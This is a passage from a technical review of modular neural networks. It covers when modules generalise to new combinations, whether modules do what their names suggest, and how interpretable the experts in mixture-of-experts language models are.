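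More varied data helped much more when Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree layout and let each module learn which words of the question to use. With one partner per character, the average error was 27.2%, worse than MAC. With two partners, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, while MAC's error still averaged 9.2%. Once the layout was right, two partners per character were usually enough for training to find the modules' roles.

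### Why a module picks up the wrong job

In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically how a module can fit its training data and still learn the wrong thing. They study linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs however many layers they have. These are much simpler than practical networks, but researchers can calculate exactly what a linear network learns.

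In one example task, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, each of which has two possible values. For each object, the network receives these three features and an input that is on only for that object. Some outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to each object. To learn the feature outputs from the features alone, a network needs three suitable examples, and four random objects are enough 91% of the time. To learn the whole task, it needs to see all eight.

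The trouble is that the serial number also predicts the feature outputs, because anyone who knows which object it is also knows its colour. Gradient descent makes use of every input that helps. According to Jarvis and colleagues' equations, after training on all the objects the share of a feature output that really comes from the features is

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + k r²)

where n is the number of features, k is the number of serial-number inputs for each object and r is their strength. With n = 3 and k = r = 1, this is 8/9, and the other 1/9 comes from the serial number. With k = 8, half of it does. That part of the answer is no use for a new object, whose serial number the network has never seen.

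Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns to rely on the features alone in any of these tasks. Giving each kind of output its own module doesn't fix this if the feature module still receives the serial number. Only completely separating both the inputs and the outputs does. For example, they say a module meant to find red may learn to look for the Ferrari logo if many of the red things in its training pictures are Ferraris.

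They also tested a non-linear network on pictures of three handwritten digits in a row. It had to identify each digit and, as a separate output, the whole number from 0 to 999. A single network trained on both tasks was poor at identifying digits in new pictures. When the researchers split the network into halves, one for each task, the half that identified digits made almost no errors. The split worked even though both halves received the whole picture, which made the separation less strict than the theory requires.

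Jarvis and colleagues conclude that modules are necessary for this kind of generalisation. But their standard is very strict. A network that takes a ninth of its answer from the serial number fails it, yet will usually still answer a yes-or-no question correctly. Their formula also implies that a network relies less on this shortcut when it has more combinations to learn from. With ten features instead of three, the serial number's share of the answer falls from one ninth to about one in a thousand.

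### What the training data has to contain

How the training data combines the parts of a task turns out to matter a great deal. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when a modular network can recover hidden modules from examples. They use a "teacher" network with M modules, each of which is a table of weights Θₘ. For each task, the teacher blends a few of these tables:

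W = Σₘ zₘ Θₘ

Here zₘ is the amount of module m in the task. A "student" network of the same form is trained on the teacher's inputs and outputs for each task, but is not given the amounts. It has to learn both the modules and the amounts.

Suppose the teacher has six modules and each task uses two. The student trains on tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student can still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. A network's hidden neurons can trade places without changing its output, so the student may have learned modules 1 to 3 with the neurons in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Adding the tables for modules 1 and 6 then combines weights that belong to different neurons. If the student also trains on tasks that combine modules 3 and 4, all six modules must use the same order, and the student can then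 handle any combination.

Schug and colleagues prove that this works in general, given unlimited examples of each task, if three conditions hold. Every module must appear in training, no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest, and the student must not be larger than the teacher. A student with enough spare modules could use a separate one for each training task without learning what the tasks share. Under these conditions, the number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

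The student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation. One of its modules might be the sum of the teacher's modules 1 and 2, and another the difference between them. The student can still build any task by combining these modules in different amounts. So a network can correctly recombine what it has learned even if none of its modules matches a single true module. A network that shows poor specialisation on Mittal and colleagues' measures may therefore still have learned the structure of its task.

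In Schug and colleagues' experiments, modular networks generalised to new combinations under these conditions and monolithic ones didn't. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, found that monolithic networks can generalise to new combinations too. The researchers gave ordinary feedforward networks a description of each task along with its input, and tested them on combinations left out of training. The networks improved steadily with more training tasks and more neurons. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the networks explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a code, a sentence or a set of examples. The researchers also proved that a monolithic network can approximate every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in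 proportion to the number of modules. A network that memorised each combination would need exponentially more, which may be why large networks tend to find the general solution. It is not known whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

The monolithic networks needed much the same training data as the modular ones. They failed when some modules never appeared or appeared only on their own, and they did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. In the successful networks, a simple linear formula applied to the hidden activity could identify which modules a task combined. These networks had therefore learned to represent the parts of the task, although nobody had built in a division between them. This result is more encouraging than that of Csordás and colleagues, whose weight masks showed small networks learning the same addition twice.

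Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that, for images, the variety of the training data mattered, not just the amount. They also showed that in an ideal case, where each concept contributes separately to the network's representation, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough. For example, a network would need to see red on only two kinds of object.

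These results weaken the claim that a network needs built-in modules to generalise to new combinations, though modules may still have an advantage in efficiency. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks, so architecture still affects how much data a network needs, which matters most where varied data is scarce or expensive.

### How much the right division is worth

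Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculate how much data a good division could save. Suppose it takes ten measurements to learn how an output varies with one input. If there are six inputs and they can interact in any way, covering every combination takes a grid of a million measurements. But if the output is a sum of six curves, each of which depends on only one quantity, the task is closer to learning six simple curves than to filling the grid.

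Boopathy and colleagues analyze a simplified model that treats the output as a linear function of the network's parameters. In this model, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number a modular network needs doesn't depend on the input dimensions. The result assumes that the task is a sum of parts, that each part depends on only a small summary of the input, and that the modular network has the same structure as the task.

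They tested the theory on sums of sine waves:

y = (1/√k) Σᵢ gᵢ(uᵢ · x)

Each gᵢ is a wavy curve, and each uᵢ is a direction, a list of numbers that reduces the whole input x to a single value. A modular network has to learn both the k directions and the curves. With ordinary training, it did worse than a monolithic network, even though its structure matched the task.

Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training to find better starting directions. If a module's direction is wrong, the module can still fit the data, but only with large weights. So they first adjusted each module's direction to minimize the weights needed to fit the data, then trained the whole network on the task. Networks that started this way needed fewer examples than either of the others, and did nearly as well as networks that started with the true directions. The method also helped networks name several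 small photographs at once, including combinations that weren't in the training data.

The gain was smaller than the theory predicts. The number of examples needed still rose with the number of dimensions, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in describing a constant number of examples as sufficient on controlled benchmarks. On a variant of the task with curved summaries of the input, the average test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the modular network with the extra step. Most of that improvement came from using modules, and the difference between the two modular networks is about as large as the uncertainty in the results.

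Ordinary training can also succeed when the wiring already divides most of the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a task with four component functions and four inputs, given to a network of four modules followed by fully connected layers that could have done some of the modules' work. Once the modules were large enough, they abruptly began to compute the component functions correctly, apart from a change of scale. Size can therefore determine whether a module learns its intended function, so a small experiment may fail only because its modules are too small.

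### A test in language models

Branch-Train-MiX is the closest comparison in a language model so far, but its division into subjects was only the designers' guess at a good one. Its small advantage over learned roles therefore doesn't measure how much the right division would help.

A better test would put a task with a known division inside ordinary language training. Researchers could mix in text that applies a few hundred invented operations, such as moving every date forward by a week or sorting a list by the length of its words. Some examples would use one operation and others would combine two. Some operations should be more common than others, as skills in language are, and the instructions should vary in wording so that no single word identifies an operation. The researchers would hold out many of the pairs for testing, but the remaining pairs should still link all the operations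 together.

They could then train several models on the same text:

- a monolithic model with the same computation per token as the mixtures of experts, and another with the same total number of parameters
- a mixture of experts with load balancing over the whole batch, and one with EMO's document pools
- a mixture of experts whose router receives the true operation
- a mixture of experts that assigns tokens by a fixed random table, to separate the benefit of a correct division from that of a merely consistent one

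The important measurement is the error on the missing pairs, at several model sizes and with different numbers of operations. Mutual information between operations and groups of experts would show whether any gain came with specialisation. If the gap between learned routing and the true division closed as the models grew, Mittal and colleagues' result would seem to be a problem of small networks without load balancing. If the gap widened with the number of operations, as theirs did, training would be missing a real benefit of the true division. If the monolithic models did as well as the model with the true division, generalisation would be a poor reason to build modules, and the case for them would have to depend on whether people can understand or remove the parts.

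## Does a module do what its name or its boundary suggests?

Inspecting or removing a module is of little use if it doesn't do the job people attribute to it. People usually infer that job from the module's name, such as "find", or from its boundary, since parts with few connections between them seem likely to do different work. Researchers have tested both inferences and found that they are often wrong.

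### A right answer from wrong steps

Neural module networks are a good test of whether modules do what their names suggest, because each name implies what the module should output. For example, a program might check the statement "All the dogs are black" against a picture of a black dog, a brown dog and a black cat. If the find module selects the brown dog and the cat but misses the black dog, the filter module, which selects for black, keeps only the cat. The system then counts two "dogs", one of them black, and correctly answers "False" even though the find module didn't find the right animals.

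Training may not correct this mistake, because the error signal comes from the final answer, which is correct in this case and so leaves almost no error to learn from. Other pictures would expose the mistake. But a true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information, while the find module has to make a separate decision about each of 36 boxes in a picture. Many patterns of wrong decisions can therefore fit the answers, especially if a later module learns to compensate.

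Subramanian and colleagues introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for how closely each module's output matches what its assigned role requires. They measured it on two tasks. One is judging whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true, and the other is answering questions about a passage of text, such as a report of a football game. They supplied the correct program whenever they measured faithfulness, so mistakes in parsing a sentence didn't count against the modules.

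For 536 of the photograph examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. A module's box counts as correct if the module gives it a probability above 0.5 and it overlaps sufficiently with an expert's box. Precision is the share of the module's selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

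F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a module selects four boxes, two of which contain dogs, and the picture has three dogs in all, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. The best possible average on this test is 0.89, because the object detector sometimes fails to propose a suitable box.

For 215 questions about text, annotators marked the phrases that each module should have selected. A text module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is

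−Σ log (probability the module puts on a marked phrase)

summed over the marked phrases, so lower is better. With one marked phrase, a module that puts half its probability there scores about 0.7, and a module that puts 1% there scores about 4.6.

### How the count module took over

The first system for photographs reached 71.2% accuracy, close to the 71.7% of a comparable network without modules, but its faithfulness score was only 0.11. Much of the unfaithfulness came from the count module.

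This module, called Layer-count, received the find module's probabilities and the visual features of the boxes, which are lists of numbers that represent what each box contains. It weighted the features by the probabilities, summed them and passed the result through a small trained network that output a number. The features came from a transformer that had already combined the picture with the sentence, so they could also contain information about what to count. The count module could therefore learn to do the work of the find and filter modules itself. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and the count module still output the correct number, three. When that happens, the find module gets little useful feedback, because the answer no longer depends much on its output.

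Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler designs, Sum-count and Graph-count. Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no parameters, so training can only correct a wrong total by changing the output of the earlier modules. But it wrongly counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog as two. Graph-count learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features, so it can't recognise objects.

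Subramanian and colleagues also found that information leaked between words. A transformer's representation of "car" in the phrase "red car" may contain the fact that the car is red. The find module can then select red cars directly, leaving nothing for the filter module to filter. To prevent this, they removed the other words from each module's input. Before this change, a module that was supposed to find llamas selected none, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating. After the change, it found them.

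The last improvement was to supervise the intermediate outputs. Before the main training, the researchers trained the find and filter modules on questions about other photographs, in which people had labelled the objects, and penalised every wrong box.

| System | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Network without modules | 71.7% | Not applicable |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
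| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words removed | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, outputs supervised | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

With Graph-count, supervising the outputs raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. All the changes together lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with Layer-count and raised faithfulness to about half of the maximum possible. These scores are averages over examples. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over every use of a module instead, Layer-count scored 0.39 and the best system 0.55, a much smaller gap.

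Even in the best system, how well a module's name fits depends on the input. The find module scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the photographs, but 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. An engineer who tested it only on dogs would greatly overestimate how well its name fits.

On the text task, supervision improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and the main performance score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Simple rules generated the labels, which were for the modules that look up numbers and dates. The general find module had no such labels, yet its faithfulness score also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6. Supervising some modules apparently left the others less room to depart from their intended roles.

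The choice of modules matters for the same reason. The program for the longest touchdown first finds all the touchdowns and then picks the one with the largest number. Without a module for picking the largest number, the find module has to find the longest touchdown by itself, so its name no longer describes what it does. A system without sorting and comparison modules had a faithfulness score of 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the supervised system that had them (lower is better). Including a module that is too flexible can also reduce faithfulness. In a system trained without example programs, adding the module that extracts an answer directly raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

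The evidence is mixed on whether unfaithful modules fail on new kinds of question. On photographs, Subramanian and colleagues tested longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful system tended to generalise best. On text, they trained the system on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, probably because a new operation on numbers works only if the previous module outputs the right numbers. Good accuracy, even on new combinations, is therefore not a substitute for checking the modules' outputs.

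### Two digits and one bit

A boundary suggests less than a name does, only that two separate modules do different work, whatever that work is. Béna and Goodman tested this on a task that seems ideal for it. Two modules each receive a picture of one handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each module needs only one bit from the other, for whether its digit is even or odd. For a 4 and a 7, the first module could recognise the 4 and pass on only that it is even, while the second recognises the 7 and passes on only that it is odd.

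Each module has n neurons, which are all connected to one another. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections exist. The standard score for structural modularity, Q, then follows from counting connections. There are n² inside each module and pn² from each module to the other, so the share of connections that lie inside a module is 1/(1 + p). If the same connections were placed at random, about half would lie inside a module. Q is the difference:

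Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

At p = 0.1, Q is 0.41, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained another small network to identify a digit from one module's activity. For ablation, they trained a readout to identify the digits from both modules, then masked one module to see which digit the readout could no longer identify. For correlation, they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

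Each method scores every combination of module and digit, rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A module's specialisation is the difference between its scores for the two digits. Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other module's digit 80% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.78, so the specialisation is only about 0.17. It is low because the module, although it handles its own digit very well, also contains most of the information about the other one.

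The networks showed only weak specialisation on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons and slightly different measures. Two of the three rose only when p was below about 0.01, or 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third, which used weight masks similar to those of Csordás and colleagues, started to rise at higher values of p, but not by much until p was below about 0.11. A network with a Q of 0.35, which most people would call clearly modular, could have almost no specialisation.

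These thresholds are less surprising given what the modules have to exchange. One connection is enough to send a single bit, so 100 connections are more than enough to send the whole digit, and the training does not penalise the modules for sending it.

The final version of the study also found that modules specialise only if the parts of the input are separable. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be the same, specialisation disappeared, because recognising one digit revealed a lot about the other. When they used letters and gave each module a different set, specialisation became stronger. Real data is often closer to the first case. For example, a picture of a horse is more likely than a picture of a car to have a green background, so a module for backgrounds would learn something about animals too.

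Scarce resources also encouraged specialisation. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when each was too small to recognise two digits. This is a problem for anyone who wants specialised modules in a large network, because developers usually add capacity to improve performance.

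Whether a module is specialised is not always a yes-or-no question. In some networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident one determined the answer. One module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context. The three measures missed this division of labour because they tested only for a division by digit.

Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single example. It dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information over many connections. When only one digit had appeared, the module meant for the other digit began to specialise in the visible one as well. A test's result can therefore depend on when a researcher measures the activity.

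These networks were tiny, with as few as 25 neurons per module in the main experiment, and the 1% threshold probably doesn't apply to other networks. But the task was so easy to divide that the result is still strong evidence against inferring specialisation from wiring alone.

### Training the weights to separate

Béna and Goodman fixed the number of connections in advance. Another option is to start with an ordinary network and add a penalty during training that pushes its weights into separate groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, called their version brain-inspired modular training, because long connections in a brain cost energy and space. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and added the cost of its connections to the usual error:

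total loss = prediction error + λ Σ d |w|

Here d is the length of a connection, w is its weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar but smaller term covers the parameters that don't belong to a connection. The method also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections. The neurons keep their weights, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

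In one test, the network had four inputs and two outputs. The first output depended only on the second and fourth inputs, and the second output only on the first and third. After training, the network had split into two parts with no visible connections between them, each linked to the inputs its output depended on. A module can't use an input that has no path to it, so missing connections can rule out a role. Wiring can't show which of the remaining roles a module has.

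In another test, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Training again produced clearly separate parts, three this time, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the parts cooperate on the same answer, much like a majority vote, although a diagram of the network might suggest that each does a different step. The comparison isn't exact, because a vote among three reliable voters would survive the loss of one. Each part probably supplies incomplete evidence that is reliable only when combined with the rest.

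Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler penalty without positions or swaps. They divided the neurons on each side of a layer into matching groups and defined clusterability as

C = Σ w² over connections within a group / Σ w² over all connections

Suppose two connections within groups have weights 3 and 4, and two between groups have weights 1 and 2. Then C = (9 + 16) / (9 + 16 + 1 + 4), or about 0.83. When all connections are within groups, C is 1. With k equal groups and random weights, it is about 1/k. Training minimises

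prediction error − λC

so it rewards the network for weakening connections between groups. The groups can be arbitrary blocks of neurons. Golechha and colleagues also tried choosing them with a clustering algorithm, but the initial advantage disappeared during training.

Ordinary training produced little separation. For a network that classified small photographs, the algorithm's best division into two groups had a clusterability of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. With the penalty, a small transformer could learn the remainder task perfectly while all its parts were fully separated.

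Golechha and colleagues then tested what each group did by running the network with only that group switched on, and again with only that group switched off. The first test shows whether a group is sufficient for a task, and the second whether it is necessary. In the photograph classifier, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised, with or without the penalty, and the version with the penalty performed worse. Golechha and colleagues concluded that their separated models were no more specialised by task than the ordinary ones.

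The penalty did shrink the part of the network needed for each class of photograph. The researchers isolated this part, called a circuit, by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference to that class. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the separated one. The connections between groups made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so their removal can't explain the difference. The penalty seems to have reorganised the rest of the network. Separation can thus make the circuit for each class smaller without giving each group a distinct job.

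In 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun criticised this approach because the separated groups didn't reliably become more specialised, a limitation Golechha and colleagues had already reported. To compare the approach with Sparse Competitive Modules, Rossigneux and Haroun measured how much information the most active group carried about a photograph's class on ImageNet-100. The score was higher with the clusterability penalty (0.049) than without it (0.036), but the difference was about as large as the uncertainty in the results.

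Ablation gave a different result. The table shows how much switching off a group reduced accuracy, both on the classes that mainly used it and on all the others.

| Network and layer | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Clusterability penalty, second layer | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 21.9 points |
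| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Clusterability penalty, third layer | 24.5 points | 10.6 points | 13.9 points |

The gap was about twice as large with the penalty, which suggests that separation made the groups more selective. However, the network used the groups very unevenly. In the third layer, the classes were as concentrated as if fewer than two of the four groups had shared them equally. One or two groups probably did much of the processing for most classes, which isn't the division a builder would want. "Not reliably more specialised" is therefore a fair summary, though the penalty does seem to have had some effect on specialisation.

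### Checking that a role is real

Information measures and ablation can disagree because information measures show what a module responds to, while ablation shows what depends on it. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, found the same disagreement when they grouped neurons, although measures of the same kind usually agreed. To establish a module's role, a builder therefore needs at least one check of each kind.

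| Check | What it can establish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with human labels | The module outputs what its name implies | Readable outputs and a few hundred labelled examples |
| Probing | The module's activity contains certain information | Labels for the sub-task and a small network to train |
| Ablation | The network needs the module for certain inputs | One run of the test set per module |
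| Running one module alone | The module can do the job without the others | One run of the test set per module |
| Activation patching | Certain activity causes a particular difference in the output | Closely matched pairs of inputs and many runs |

The most direct way to check a module with a name and a readable output is to compare its output with human labels. Labeling the 536 and 215 examples that Subramanian and colleagues used costs little compared with training a large model. The examples should include rare cases, given how badly the find module did on safety pins. An expert in a language model can't be checked this way, because its output is a long list of numbers with no agreed correct value.

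Probing is simple, but its results are easy to misread. In their first study, Béna and Goodman found that retraining a module's whole output layer let it identify digits very well even when the module's own connections were random and untrained. The module's activity still contained the image, and the new layer learned to recognise the digit from it. They solved this by forcing the information through only five neurons. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a simple way to detect the problem.

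Ablation needs a comparison as well, since even arbitrary blocks in an ordinary network can show a gap of about 11 points. A module may also seem unnecessary only because another does the same job. Testing modules in pairs can reveal this, but the number of pairs grows quickly. A single layer with 384 experts, as in Kimi K2, has 73,536 pairs.

Activation patching is more precise. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to look for neurons that detect closed loops in handwritten digits. The network first processes an 8, which has closed loops, and then a 3, which is similar but has none. The researcher copies one neuron's activity from the first run into the second and lets the network finish. If the output moves towards that for the 8, the neuron helps to distinguish the two digits. The researcher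 repeats this for every neuron and ranks them, and the highest-ranked neurons form the circuit. Nainani found that brain-inspired modular training led to smaller and better circuits and made them faster to find.

The conclusion's reliability depends on the pairs of inputs. An 8 also has more ink on its left side than a 3, so a neuron that passes the test might detect strokes on the left rather than loops. Nainani's second pair, 5 and 6, has the same weakness because the 6 has an extra stroke on the left. A 0 or a 9 would be a useful further test, because a loop detector should respond to those too.

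Builders can also make a module more likely to take its intended role by withholding inputs it doesn't need, keeping later modules too simple to take over its job, and supervising its outputs where labels exist. In the photograph experiments, this lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which may be acceptable if people are going to rely on the intermediate steps. Further training can change the roles, as it did in Branch-Train-MiX, where the code expert became the main expert for mathematics, so builders have to repeat their checks on the final model.

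## Are the parts of a modular network easier to understand?

In 2026, researchers who examined the experts in language models reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One group described experts as narrow specialists whose jobs can each be described in a sentence, while another called expert specialisation a myth.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to understand a part. The weakest claim is that someone can give the part a plausible label, and most of the evidence concerns this claim. A stronger claim is that the label predicts what the part does on new text and what the model loses when the part is removed. The strongest is that the labels of all the parts together explain how the model reaches its answers.

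### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and recipes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activities. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other.

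Suppose two neurons represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the neurons' activities by that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When only the second feature is present, the three readings are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. When the second and third are both present, the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so each appears at half strength. If the two rarely occur together, the benefit of representing an extra feature outweighs this error. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is present.

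Sparse routing might reduce the problem, because features in different experts don't share neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using small networks that had to compress a list of features and then recover it. With 20 features, an undivided network with six hidden dimensions represented ten of them, and any two could interfere. Three experts with two dimensions each represented eight, and only features in the same expert could interfere. In a larger version with 100 features, superposition fell as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20. The undivided network still recovered the features more accurately, because representing more of them helps recovery, but the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

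The toy result is limited evidence about individual neurons, because Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert "more monosemantic" when its features interfere less. Two features at right angles don't interfere, but each can still be spread over the same two neurons, which makes both neurons polysemantic.

### Looking for a single neuron

In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for cleaner neurons in real language models. They used k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues' *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that measures how many neurons are needed to recognise a concept.

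The researcher picks a concept, such as whether a token belongs to a superscript in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and collects tokens with and without it. Each neuron j then gets a score:

aⱼ = |average activity with the concept − average activity without it|

A neuron that averages 2.0 on superscripts and 0.1 on everything else scores 1.9, while one that averages 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.1. The researcher keeps the k neurons with the highest scores, trains a simple classifier on those alone, and tests it on held-out tokens. If the classifier does almost as well with one neuron as with 64, that neuron is mostly dedicated to the concept. If the classifier keeps improving as k grows, the concept is spread over many neurons.

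Herbst and colleagues did this for six mixtures of experts and six dense models, meaning models without experts. Their 58 concepts included parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and computer code, and simple properties of text such as capital letters. The mixtures of experts did better in every category. The gap was widest at k = 1, where a single expert neuron often detected a concept almost perfectly. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

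The advantage grew with sparser routing. The neurons in Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts per layer, were less clean than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. If this trend holds, developers who add experts to save computation are also making their models easier to understand.

### An uneven search

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues compared the best layer of a dense model with the best single expert anywhere in a mixture of experts. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. Both choices may favour the modular models, the first because a mixture of experts usually has more experts to choose from than a dense model has layers.

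| | Qwen3-4B (dense) | Mixtral | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts to choose from | 36 layers | 256 experts | 6,144 experts |
| Neurons in those parts | 0.35 million | 3.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Average tokens left per part, out of 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 | About 310 |

Even if all the neurons were equally polysemantic, the best of 6,144 parts would usually look better than the best of 36. Scores based on 310 tokens also vary more by chance than scores based on 5,000, so the top score is more likely to be a product of chance unless researchers choose the best part on one set of tokens and score it on another. The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has far more experts to choose from than Mixtral and fewer tokens for each.

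The filter can also change the share of test tokens that have the concept. Suppose the router sends one expert mostly superscripts, so that 90% of its remaining tokens have the concept. Unless someone rebalances the tokens, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score (the combination of precision and recall) of 0.95 without using any neuron. In other cases the filter may make the test harder, since tokens that reach the same expert tend to be similar.

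Both choices are reasonable. An expert never acts on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, so its behaviour on them is irrelevant. Herbst and colleagues also wanted to find the upper limit for each kind of model, and a clean neuron is useful wherever it is. But this means that part of the advantage may come from having more neurons, not from routing. The OLMo comparison doesn't rule this out, because the two models have about the same total number of parameters but OLMoE has about three times as many neurons, divided among 1,024 experts instead of 32 layers.

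*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports the same advantage for experts, but it uses the same filter and also picks the best expert. A fairer comparison would divide each dense layer into as many blocks of neurons as there are experts and give each block a similarly filtered share of the tokens. If the best block then did as well as the best expert, the advantage would come from the search.

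### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts rather than neurons. They measured an expert's effect on a token as the size of its output multiplied by its router weight, and collected the passages where this effect was largest. They gave a language model 20 of these passages and the tokens that the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label for the expert. They then gave a second language model the label, ten more passages on which the expert was highly active, and ten passages from other experts, and had it sort the passages into the two groups.

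Most experts scored above 0.8 on this test. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts do narrow tasks, rather than specializing in broad subjects or merely detecting particular tokens. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. Others continue chemical names after endings such as "-amine", or complete the abbreviations of role-playing games. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

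To check that the experts do these tasks, the researchers wrote new sentences from the labels. For an expert that completes idioms, they might write "We need to address the elephant in the room". The expert should be active on "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that raised the target word's score the most. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it inactive 80% of the time.

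These figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so nearly any expert that runs and helps predict the target word at all is in the top eight. An expert chosen at random would be inactive on a given token 87.5% of the time. The cases where the expert ranked first are better evidence. The test also measures each expert's direct contribution to the output without switching the expert off, so it can't show what the model would do without it.

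Another test grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's preferred words differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. Some of that difference is automatic, because merging clusters can lower this kind of score but can't raise it. The comparatively low score with ten broad clusters is better evidence, because a specialist in a whole subject should have scored highly there too.

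The labels that failed show that a label based on an expert's strongest responses can be accurate about those responses and still leave out most of what the expert does. One expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". It also completed words like "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The expert was active on every passage that the label picked out, but the label missed 70% of the passages on which the expert was active.

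### The same labels on ordinary text

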